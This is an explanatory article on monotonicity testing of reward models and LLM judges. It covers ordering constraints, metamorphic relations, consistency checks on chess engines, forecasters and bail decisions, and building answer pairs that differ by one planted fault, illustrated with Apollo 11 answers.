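# Monotonicity testing of learned reward models and AI evaluators

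## What a monotonicity test checks

A monotonicity test checks whether a learned scorer, meaning any trained model that assigns quality scores or preferences to outputs, ranks outputs in their known order of quality. The order is usually known because one output is a copy of another with a fault added. If adding a factual error to an answer raises its score, the scorer has failed on that pair, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct score. Developers use learned scorers to train language models and to choose between their outputs, so this defect can affect the systems that rely on the scorer.

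### The scorers under test

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label on each pair for the response that a person preferred. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the loss as

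$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. If the preferred response scores 2 points above the other, the loss on that pair is about 0.13; if it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing in the formula. This is why, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, differences in reward predict preferences while the absolute reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own. The finished model nevertheless assigns a number to any single response, as *GRAM* (2025) notes, so a tester can score each version of an answer separately. The loss is also an average over the training pairs. A low average leaves room for the model to get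 one particular kind of pair wrong every time.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (one output at a time), pairwise judging (choose the better of two) and listwise judging (rank several). A pointwise judge returns a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) ranks outputs by sorting such scores.

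Other scorers evaluate longer work. Process reward models evaluate a single reasoning step or a whole trajectory, whereas outcome reward models evaluate only the final answer (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*). A trajectory is the full record of what an agent did: its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), the model scores each step given the steps before it, and the trajectory's score is the sum or mean of the step scores. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) compares pairs of trajectories with the same user intent and environment state, so that only the agent's conduct differs.

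Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase the score. Best-of-N selection generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and beam search uses step scores to choose which partial solutions to extend. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with grading and other work that needs an absolute judgment.

### Orders and violations

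An ordering constraint is a statement that one output must not score below another on a named criterion. Write $y \succ_c y'$ when $y$ is better than $y'$ on criterion $c$, both being responses to the same prompt $x$. This relation is a partial order: it is transitive, no output is better than itself, and some pairs of outputs may have no ranking at all. For a scorer $s$ the constraint then reads

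$$y \succ_c y' \;\Rightarrow\; s(x,y) \ge s(x,y').$$

For example, a prompt might ask when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and what each crew member did. A correct answer, labeled A0, is: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." Each later answer keeps the earlier errors and adds one more. The criterion is factual accuracy, and the scores in the last two columns are invented.

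| Version | Year | With Armstrong on the surface | In orbit | Errors | Reward model | Judge (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1969 | Aldrin | Collins | 0 | 2.1 | 9 |
| A1 | 1968 | Aldrin | Collins | 1 | 1.4 | 9 |
| A2 | 1968 | Aldrin | Lovell | 2 | 1.6 | 7 |
| A3 | 1968 | Conrad | Lovell | 3 | −0.3 | 6 |

The four versions form six ordered pairs. A violation occurs when the scores break the tester's stated constraint. The reward model scores A2 above A1 although A2 has one more error. This kind of violation, where the worse output scores strictly higher, is called an inversion. The judge gives both A0 and A1 a 9, and whether this tie counts as a violation depends on the constraint. The judge passes on all six pairs under weak monotonicity, which uses $\ge$, but fails on the tied pair under strict monotonicity, which uses $>$.

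We can rank the versions in the table because each has all the faults of the one above it. If one version had only the wrong year and another had only the wrong man in orbit, neither would contain the other's error, so this method would give no reason to rank them. A tester who wants to rank them has to argue separately that one mistake is worse.

Weak monotonicity alone is easy to satisfy, because a scorer that returned 7 for everything would pass. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes such a scorer in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward there combines a judge's score for the reasoning with the success of the execution that follows. If the judge gives every attempt in the group the same score, it contributes nothing, and the expected reward ranks the attempts exactly by their chances of successful execution.

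Real judges come close to this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge produced only about 20 distinct values, and 67 per cent of response pairs tied. So it is usually better to test the strict form, provided that the scale has enough grades (a judge with five grades cannot separate six levels of quality). Scoring the results then involves deciding how to count ties and how large a reversal must be to exceed noise.

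A pairwise judge returns a verdict instead of a number, so an inversion is a verdict for the worse output and a tie is a verdict of "equal". The same paper tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs in both formats and found that direct comparison almost always favoured one output, while separate scores often tied. But with separate scores, three correct neighbouring comparisons in the table guarantee the other three. Pairwise verdicts carry no such guarantee, so the tester has to collect all six.

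### Why order matters more than the size of the score

Suppose a system generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make this into a general argument. Let $r$ be the true reward, which nobody observes, and $\hat r$ the learned one. For any two distinct prompt-response pairs they require

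$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0,$$

so that the learned difference always has the same sign as the true one. This implies that $\hat r = h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. Such a function can stretch or squeeze the scale but can never change which response comes out on top, and for selection among sampled responses that is sufficient. They call the property order consistency. Bradley-Terry training is one way to pursue it, and they propose an ordinary binary classifier as another.

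A monotonicity test checks this condition on a sample of pairs. The tester cannot compute $r$ for A0 or A1 but knows the sign of the difference, which is enough to check the inequality. The test is narrower than the condition of Sun and colleagues, which also applies across different prompts, but comparisons within a prompt are enough for choosing among responses to that prompt.

The order of scores also seems to hold when the raw numbers change. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports rerunning two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with two alternative prompt templates, averaging 64 calls for each candidate solution. The templates shifted the scale of the scores, but the rank correlations between templates stayed above 0.9. A test that required a score of at least 8 for a correct answer could have passed under one template and failed under another.

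The argument is about selection, and it weakens where the size of the score also matters, as in policy-gradient training, the common form of reinforcement learning for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an accurate reward model can produce arbitrarily slow improvement compared with a much less accurate one if its scores for the outputs the language model generates are too close together. A reward model could therefore pass every strict monotonicity test and still be a poor one to train on.

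Changing step scores in a way that preserves their order can still change the order of their sums. For example, if one trajectory has step scores of 3 and 3 and another has 5 and 0, their totals are 6 and 5. Squaring every score keeps the steps in the same order but changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the second trajectory now ranks higher. The tester should therefore test the total if the system uses it to select trajectories.

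### Preference accuracy and invariance tests

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy on human preference data, the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred gets the higher score. A monotonicity test measures something very similar, but the way someone built the pair, rather than a vote, determines which response should score higher.

Human votes are noisy. *MindTailor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues in which agreement between human raters was about 0.63 when ties counted as a label and 0.81 without them. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate-level students compared answers to 50 questions, with the two presentation orders of each pair going to different people, and their judgments were also far from consistent. The noise is probably worst when two answers are close in quality, which is where a scorer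 most needs checking. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards certainty as the gap in quality widens. In one worked case, with normally distributed quality and a middling annotator, only about 67.5 per cent of labels are correct. A built pair avoids this problem because its order doesn't depend on votes. A1 is A0 with the wrong year, so A0 is more accurate even if half of all readers would miss the mistake.

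Preference pairs also tend to differ in many respects, such as length, tone and correctness, so a wrong score on one pair does not identify the cause. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 predicted which reward model would train the better language model substantially less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set did. Since building a pair requires no vote, a tester can start from those training prompts. However, artificial faults may not resemble the ones that models make, and a failure rate on built pairs does not convert into an error rate on natural pairs.

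An invariance test uses an alteration that should leave the score unchanged, such as writing "July 20, 1969" for "20 July 1969" in A0. A monotonicity test needs to be paired with an invariance test, because a scorer that took a point off for every edit would put A0 to A3 in perfect order without detecting a single error. That scorer would fail the invariance test because it would also take a point off for the new date format. A scorer that always returned the same score would pass every invariance test but fail every strict monotonicity test.

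### Where the idea comes from

The underlying method comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses programs that lack a test oracle, a practical way to decide whether an output is correct. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large undirected network. Checking that a path of length $p$ from $x$ to $y$ is the shortest may be infeasible. But the program should also return $p$ for the path from $y$ to $x$, and the shortest distances it returns from $x$ to any point on the path and from that point to $y$ should add up to $p$. If either check fails, the program has a bug, whatever the correct length is.

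Rules of this kind are now called metamorphic relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define them as implications: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be too. An ordering constraint is one example, since it requires that adding a fault to a response must not raise its score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, emphasise that such a relation is a necessary condition of correctness. A violation therefore reveals a fault, but no number of passes proves correctness. This reasoning also requires that the relation hold for the case being tested, which can't be assumed for text. When Cho and colleagues manually checked 937 reported violations, only about 60 per cent were genuine.

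*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) made monotonicity a test target for machine learning. Its classifiers take tables of features, and a classifier is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the prediction. In the paper's running example, a decision tree fits all of a bank's monotone training data but is not itself monotone. The data contains no case in which a longer contract goes with a smaller loan, yet the tree assigns a "high" loan to an applicant with a contract of 9 and a "medium" one to an otherwise identical applicant with a contract of 10. These two applicants form a counterexample, the equivalent of a violating test pair, and the paper's main contribution is an algorithm that searches for such pairs. Sharma and Wehrheim call monotonicity "weak" when all other features stay fixed and "strong" when they may vary, so the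 terms do not refer to the difference between $\ge$ and $>$.

Text has no numeric feature to increase, so someone has to write the worse version. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this for sentiment classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy*, using the directional expectation tests in their CheckList method. They added negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial model failed 34.6 per cent of the time. The tweets needed no labels because the test checked only how the prediction changed. *SANE* (2026) applies the approach to LLM judges with test recipes, each pairing a rule for altering an output with the expected effect on the score.

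In research on preference learning, "monotonicity" can also mean that adding a preference for response $y$ over response $z$ to the training data raises the score of $y$. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove under mild assumptions that a small addition of this kind does not lower the score of $y$ relative to that of $z$, although the score of $y$ itself may fall.

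## Choosing an order the scorer must respect

Every monotonicity test depends on a claim that one output is better than another. If the claim is wrong, the test reports a defect when a scorer correctly breaks the order. The tester therefore needs a way to justify the order without knowing the correct score of either output.

### Arguments that establish an order

The simplest argument for ranking one output above another, used for the Apollo answers A0 to A3, is that the worse output has every fault of the better one and at least one more. Write $F(y)$ for the set of faults in output $y$ on the chosen criterion. If $F(y)$ is a proper subset of $F(y')$, then $y$ is better. Nobody has to decide how serious a wrong year is, as long as it counts against the answer.

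A tester can also compare outputs criterion by criterion. Suppose a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time, has $K$ criteria, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. If $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ on every criterion and better on one, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k(y) > \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k(y')$$

for any positive weights $w_k$. Two people who disagree about the weights still have to agree on this order. They do have to agree that every criterion on the list deserves a positive weight, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

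Logic also justifies an order when the scorer returns a probability. "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969" implies "Apollo 11 landed in 1969", so the precise claim cannot be more probable than the vague one. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this rule to test forecasts, requiring that the forecast for A not exceed the forecast for B if A implies B. They also require that the forecast for "A and B" not exceed the forecast for either part. So adding another claim, even a true and useful one, can't raise the probability that an entire answer is correct.

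### From a relation between inputs to a relation between answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put such arguments into one form. They wanted to test models on questions where people cannot check the answers. Their framework needs a relation $P$ between inputs that a person can verify, and a relation $Q$ that must then hold between the true answers. A model $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

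$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots\big).$$

If $P$ holds, the true answers satisfy $Q$, so if the model's answers break $Q$, at least one of them is wrong. The test does not identify which. In one of their examples, a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, so it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40 per cent, the first forecast may be too high, the second too low, or both may be wrong.

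For a learned scorer, each input is a prompt and a response. $P$ might be "the second response is the first with one false statement added", and $Q$ is then "the second score is no higher than the first". A reward model's scores have no correct absolute value, so a violation means that the difference between the two scores has the wrong sign, and neither score can be called wrong on its own.

The framework assumes that a true answer exists even if nobody knows it. This is reasonable for a chess position, which has a definite result under perfect play. It is less obvious for an essay's overall quality, which is one reason to define the order by a narrow criterion such as factual accuracy.

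### Tests on chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues applied the framework to models available in 2023, including Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Four of their chess checks are invariance tests. Three compare positions of equal value: a board without pawns before and after rotation or reflection, a position before and after the only legal move, and a position before and after the two sides exchange their pieces. The fourth plays the engine's recommended move, which should leave the rating almost unchanged.

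The forecasting test asked the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict 50 quantities, each for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some were sporting records, such as the men's 100 metres, where the record time cannot rise. Others were running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, which cannot fall. In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo read a suspect's record and answered yes, no or undecided on whether to grant bail. For each of 1,560 real suspects, the researchers wrote five milder records and five more serious ones by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. A more serious record should never improve the suspect's chances of bail.

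| Check | Model | Sample | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | Leela Chess Zero | 200,000 positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 | 0.6% |
| Recommended move played | Leela Chess Zero | 400,000 positions | Same | 0.2% |
| Forced move played | Leela Chess Zero | 400,000 positions | Same | 0.05% |
| Sides exchanged | Leela Chess Zero | 400,000 positions | Same | 0.01% |
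| Forecasts over five years | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 questions | Strength above 0.2 | 42% |
| Forecasts over five years | GPT-4 | 50 questions | Strength above 0.2 | 16% |
| Bail decisions | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,560 suspects | Decision moves the wrong way | 5% |

The chess failure rates depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the rate for rotated and reflected boards is 20.2 per cent. The rates also depend on the search method, since a genetic search found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

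The strength of a forecasting violation is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the order they should follow across the years. If a model swaps two neighbouring years and gets the rest right, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the strength is 0.05. The table leaves out such series, although they break the order, so the share of series with some break is probably higher than 42 and 16 per cent. The rates fell to 26 and 12 per cent with more random sampling and a median over six calls instead of three.

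Only 10 of the 78 bail violations were flips between yes and no. The others involved "undecided", which the researchers treated as lying between the two. That seems reasonable, but it means that most of the violations depend on how the researchers ordered the answers as well as the records.

These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Paleka and colleagues later tested newer forecasters, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on ten logical rules. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules but was weak for others. This is evidence that violations can indicate how good a model is at its actual task, although the result may not carry over from forecasting to scoring text.

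*Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pairs of chess positions related by a half-turn of the board. The best model gave ratings within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other for only 10.6 per cent of pairs. Many failures were refusals to rate, because the models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. Conventional engines do better. The paper cites a replication in which Stockfish, another superhuman engine, became much more consistent when it searched more deeply.

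### Hard and soft constraints

Fluri and colleagues mainly use "hard" constraints, which hold in every case. This favours soundness (every reported violation is a real error) over completeness (the test finds every error). Soft constraints, which usually hold, give the tester many more pairs to try, but a person then has to check each reported violation.

Earlier studies asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues used the same records but asked whether the suspect should get bail. They chose this question because a more serious record can't be a reason to grant bail, which gives a hard constraint on the answers. The earlier question doesn't give one, because past some number of crimes, one more might conceivably go with a lower chance of reoffending.

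A detail of the alteration can also keep a constraint from holding strictly. In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs that Hu and colleagues used, the original position still allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were not strictly equivalent. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish rated its two positions within 80 centipawns of each other. This filter is sensible, but it makes the equivalence depend partly on another fallible evaluator. Paleka and colleagues likewise had a language model reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation.

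Soundness matters most when violations are rare. If the tester's order is wrong in 5 per cent of pairs, a perfect scorer would show a violation rate of 5 per cent, the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on bail. With text, the share of bad relations can be far larger, as Cho and colleagues found when they checked reported violations by hand. Fluri and colleagues nevertheless expect that testers may have to relax soundness as models improve, since hard constraints alone may find too few errors. A tester can address both concerns by using soft constraints to look for possible violations and calculating violation rates only from hard constraints or from pairs that a person has checked.

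### The order depends on the criterion

Suppose we add a true, relevant sentence to A0: "They spent about two and a half hours outside." The longer answer is no less accurate and may cover the question better, but it is less concise. A scorer instructed to value concision can correctly lower the score, while a scorer of coverage has no reason to do so.

| Change to A0 | Accuracy | Coverage | Concision |
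|---|---|---|---|
| Add a true, relevant detail | Unchanged | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Repeat a sentence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower |
| Change 1969 to 1968 | Lower | Unchanged, if coverage means addressing each part of the question | Unchanged |
| Leave out Collins | Unchanged | Lower | No constraint |

The last entry effectively sets no order, because the shorter answer no longer completes the whole task and people disagree about whether such an answer counts as concise. The tester should settle cases like this before building pairs, or leave them out.

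The table also helps with scorers that return a single number for overall quality, as most reward models do. Repeating a sentence harms concision and improves nothing, so the altered answer should not score higher overall. Adding the detail about the moonwalk harms one criterion and may improve another, so its effect on overall quality depends on how the criteria are weighted, which nobody has stated. A tester who called the longer answer worse would be testing whether the reward model matches the tester's own preference for short answers.

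The right order for precision also depends on what the scorer measures. Replacing "20 July 1969" with "1969" makes the statement less informative but at least as likely to be true. A scorer that estimates the probability of correctness should therefore not lower its score, but one that measures helpfulness probably should, because the prompt asks when the landing took place.

### When meeting a criterion does not improve the answer

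Comparing outputs criterion by criterion only works if each criterion matters. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed criterion that does not. The question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the existing rubric requires the answer 29. The proposed criterion requires the response to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps.

To test the new criterion, the researchers start with an answer that meets it, which factorises 21, 27 and 33 and then explains why 29 is prime. The edit that breaks the criterion removes the reasoning and leaves only the letter of the correct option. A language model that compares the two prefers the original answer. This is only weak evidence that the criterion matters, because the edit removed the whole justification along with the two-step format.

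Yang and colleagues therefore also run the comparison in the other direction. They generate the best answer they can that breaks the criterion: 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, so it must be the prime. They then edit this answer to split its reasoning into two steps. The language model now rates the two answers equally, so the method rejects the criterion.

A monotonicity test that required the two-step answer to score strictly higher would have failed a scorer for correctly giving these answers the same score. The weak constraint, with $\ge$, allows the tie, but it too would be wrong if splitting the reasoning padded the answer and made it worse. An easy way to find such problems before testing a scorer is to build the pair in both directions, once by removing the property from an answer that has it and once by adding it to a good answer that lacks it.

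The verdicts in this method come from a language model, which can make the same mistakes as the scorers under test. But the second comparison has some independent support. Yang and colleagues measured how often the finished rubrics picked the better response in nine existing sets of labelled pairs. Average accuracy was 79.2 per cent with both comparisons and 76.1 per cent without the second.

Counting satisfied criteria can also rank a wrong answer above a right one, which is worse than a false strict order. In another of their examples, the correct answer to a question is Canberra. One response gives that answer but breaks two style criteria, and another gives a wrong answer but meets both. With equal weights, the right response scores one out of three and the wrong one scores two. Neither response does at least as well as the other on every criterion, so dominance does not order them. The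 right response should rank higher because correctness matters more than style, and the tester has to state that priority explicitly.

### Outputs that the tester should leave unranked

Many pairs of outputs have no defensible order, such as an answer whose only error is the year and one whose only error is the name of the man in orbit. The tester should treat these outputs as incomparable, so that the scorer can rank them either way or tie them without failing. Treating them as equal would make any difference in score a violation.

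Inclusion leaves a larger share of pairs unordered as the number of possible faults grows. With three possible faults there are $2^3 = 8$ versions of an answer and 28 pairs, of which inclusion orders $3^3 - 2^3 = 19$ and leaves out 9. With five possible faults there are 32 versions and 496 pairs, of which inclusion orders only 211, or 43 per cent. One way to order the remaining pairs is to give each fault a weight.

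The weights in existing rubrics are a weak basis for choosing an order. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights in rubrics that human experts wrote, for two benchmarks of professional and computing tasks, with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that the panel thought less essential. The panel consisted of five expert roles played by a language model, so the panel may have been wrong in some of these cases. An order based on those weights would still rest on a disputed judgment, so a violation could not show that the scorer was at fault.

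Forcing an order also adds false violations. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have no defensible order, and the tester guesses an order for those 20. A scorer that gets the other 80 right will still show about 10 violations. The tester cannot distinguish these from real errors without re-examining the pairs.

The problem remains when people are asked to choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where a rater picks one option, such as win, tie or lose, with a method where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. Forced choice records less information when more than one option is reasonable, because a rater who could accept either answer as the better one has to pick, and the record then looks the same as that of a rater who was certain. A tester using human judgment for these pairs should let raters mark both directions as reasonable,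 and drop the pairs where they do.

### A worked specification

A written specification lets other people challenge the order before anyone runs the test. The specification below covers the Apollo answers and similar short factual answers. Its criterion, alteration and expected relation form a test recipe like those in *SANE*, and the remaining entries define where it applies.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
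| Criterion | Factual accuracy: whether the statements in the answer are true. Length, style and coverage do not count. |
| Alteration | Replace one correct year or name with a false one of the same kind. Change nothing else. |
| Expected relation | The altered answer scores strictly lower: $s(x,y) > s(x,y')$. A tie is a violation, and the tester records it separately from an inversion. |
| Scope | Prompts that ask for specific facts, and answers that state the altered fact once. Both versions get the same prompt and scoring instructions. The base item may already contain other errors. |
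| Exceptions | Drop the pair if reliable sources disagree about the fact, if the new value is true on another reasonable reading, or if the change makes some other false statement true. Also drop it if the base item already has the lowest possible score. |

The alteration changes years and names but not days, because a changed day may still be defensible. For example, it was already 21 July in Tokyo when Apollo 11 landed, so a scorer might be right to accept "21 July" in place of "20 July". Changing 1969 to 1968 makes the date wrong in every time zone.

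All three steps from A0 to A3 fit the specification, since each replaces one year or name. The expected relation is strict, so the judge's tie between A0 and A1 and the reward model's inversion between A1 and A2 are both violations.

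## Building pairs that differ by one fault

Once the specification is written, a tester takes a sound original output (the base item), inserts one fault of a named type, and leaves the rest unchanged. The tester then confirms that the fault is present and matters, and scores both versions under the same conditions. Because the versions differ by only one fault, the tester can identify the likely cause of a wrong score, which ordinary preference pairs don't allow. If the faulty version, A1, scores above the original, A0, the scorer has probably mishandled the year.

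### The procedure

The base item needs to be sounder when the scorer returns one of two verdicts than when it returns a score on a scale. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, planted errors in answers to test LLM judges. They checked only a quarter of the original answers by hand, on the grounds that the test concerns the direction of the change in score. This is reasonable for a score on a scale, but it works less well for a judge that returns "safe" or "unsafe". If the judge already rates a flawed base item "unsafe", it cannot give the version with the added fault a lower verdict.

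Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the trajectories of AI agents working with simulated health records. A trajectory could serve as a base only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent was right to order nothing, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

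A tester can insert the fault with a fixed rule or ask a language model to write it. Rules make exact edits but suit only simple faults. Language models can write subtler ones, but they don't always follow the tester's instructions. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced the wrong type of error, or described an error it had not inserted. Their annotators therefore compared every altered answer with its original and marked it valid, invalid or harmless.

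The rest of the text stays unchanged except where it repeats the altered value. If the tester changes only one mention, the text contradicts itself, and a scorer that has not learned the right value can still detect the contradiction. Ghafouri avoided this by also updating the final answer when it mentioned an altered dose. The specification for the Apollo answers avoids it by requiring each answer to state the altered fact only once.

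The fault also has to appear in what the scorer reads. An agent that skips a required blood test can give the same final answer as one that runs it. If the scorer reads only that answer, its input is identical for both versions, so it cannot tell them apart except by chance.

Testing a pointwise scorer under the same conditions means using the same prompt, instructions, scale and settings, and scoring each version in a separate call. A pairwise judge sees both versions at once and may favour whichever comes first, so Doddapaneni and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Repeating calls also helps because judges are not fully consistent. When Ghafouri evaluated a tenth of the trajectories again, the verdicts agreed 93.4 per cent of the time.

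### One pair worked through

The base item, A0, meets the criterion of factual accuracy because its date and three names are correct. Changing the year from "1969" to "1968" introduces one factual error and produces A1.

Before scoring, the tester compares the two texts and finds that only one word, the year, has changed. The year is now wrong, and no other statement in the answer depends on it, so the edit adds exactly one error. That error matters because the prompt asks when the landing took place.

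For the invariance test, the tester also makes a control, a harmless edit of about the same size as the fault. Here it changes "stayed in orbit" to "remained in orbit", which replaces one word, as the fault does, but keeps every statement true. The scores below are invented, and those for A0 and A1 are the same as before.

| Version | Change to A0 | Reward model | Judge (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
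| A0 | None | 2.1 | 9 |
| A1 | "1969" becomes "1968" | 1.4 | 9 |
| Control | "stayed" becomes "remained" | 2.0 | 9 |

The reward model's score falls by 0.7 for the wrong year and by 0.1 for the harmless edit, so the error probably causes most of the drop. The judge gives all three versions a 9, which breaks the strict constraint. The tester should read any explanation the judge writes, because "All the facts are correct" points to a different defect from "the year is off by one, but the answer is complete".

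One pair is weak evidence about a scorer, since the result may depend on the particular fact used or on noise. So the tester repeats the test with many base items and reports each fault type separately.

### The first tests of text metrics

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea behind CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a year earlier, to automatic metrics that score generated text. It tests 25 metrics using 34 templates for altering a text, aimed at 18 criteria across six tasks such as translation and summarisation. One template changes names, so that "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic", which should lower the score. Others, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours", should leave the score unchanged.

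Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of alteration changed a text. The researchers then compared the human penalty with the metric's:

$$s = \big(h(\hat p) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat p) - f(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original text, $\hat p$ the altered one, $h$ the human score and $f$ the metric's score, both scaled from 0 to 1. If a wrong name lowers the human score by 0.6 and the metric's score by 0.1, then $s = -0.6 + 0.1 = -0.5$.

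BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, three metrics built on pretrained language models, were among those that agreed best with human ratings, but they deviated substantially from the human penalties when a translation contained an added negation or a changed name or number. The deviation depends on the size of the penalty, while a monotonicity test checks only whether the worse text scores lower. The metric in the example lowered its score for the worse text, so it would pass a monotonicity test despite its large deviation. The results of Sai and colleagues therefore show that these metrics penalised serious faults too lightly, but some of the deviations may not be monotonicity violations.

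He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested only the direction of the score change. For translation, they took two human translations of each source text, used one as the reference and scored the other against it. They then damaged the scored translations and scored them again. A metric failed if the damaged set did not score below the original set. Comparing whole sets is a lenient test, since a metric can get many individual pairs wrong and still score the damaged set lower on average.

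Even so, some metrics failed badly. One was MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. The researchers took passages of about 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones. This cut the score by 99.4 per cent at the end of the passage, but by only 1.3 per cent at the beginning. MAUVE takes its features from the last token, and its default model, GPT-2, mostly attends to recent text. When the researchers used a different model, RoBERTa, the score fell by about 96 per cent in both positions. A tester who always put the fault in the last sentence would have missed the problem, so it helps to place each type of fault at several points in the text.

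He et al. also warn against concluding too much from a passed test. BLEU, an older metric based on word overlap, passed all their translation tests, although newer metrics agree better with human ratings. They add that synthetic faults do not cover real errors well.

### FBI and LLM judges

The 2024 study by Doddapaneni and colleagues applied the method to LLM judges under the name FBI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts and then altered those answers. The set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain faults in 22 categories and 516 contain harmless changes and serve as controls. The fault categories cover long-form writing, factual accuracy, instruction following and reasoning. They include spelling errors, wrong numbers (1887 instead of 1987), doing less than the prompt requires, and a wrong final result after a correct calculation.

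The researchers tested five judges in three scoring modes: scoring a single answer, choosing between two answers, and scoring an answer with the original as a reference. The table gives results for GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The single-answer rows show the share of altered answers whose score did not change. The pairwise row shows the share of comparisons in which the judge did not prefer the original or, for harmless edits, in which it accepted both answers. The last row shows the share of altered answers that still got a perfect score.

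| Mode and prompt | Long-form faults | Factual faults | Instruction faults | Reasoning faults | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Single answer, with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Single answer, with explanation and rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Pairwise, with criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
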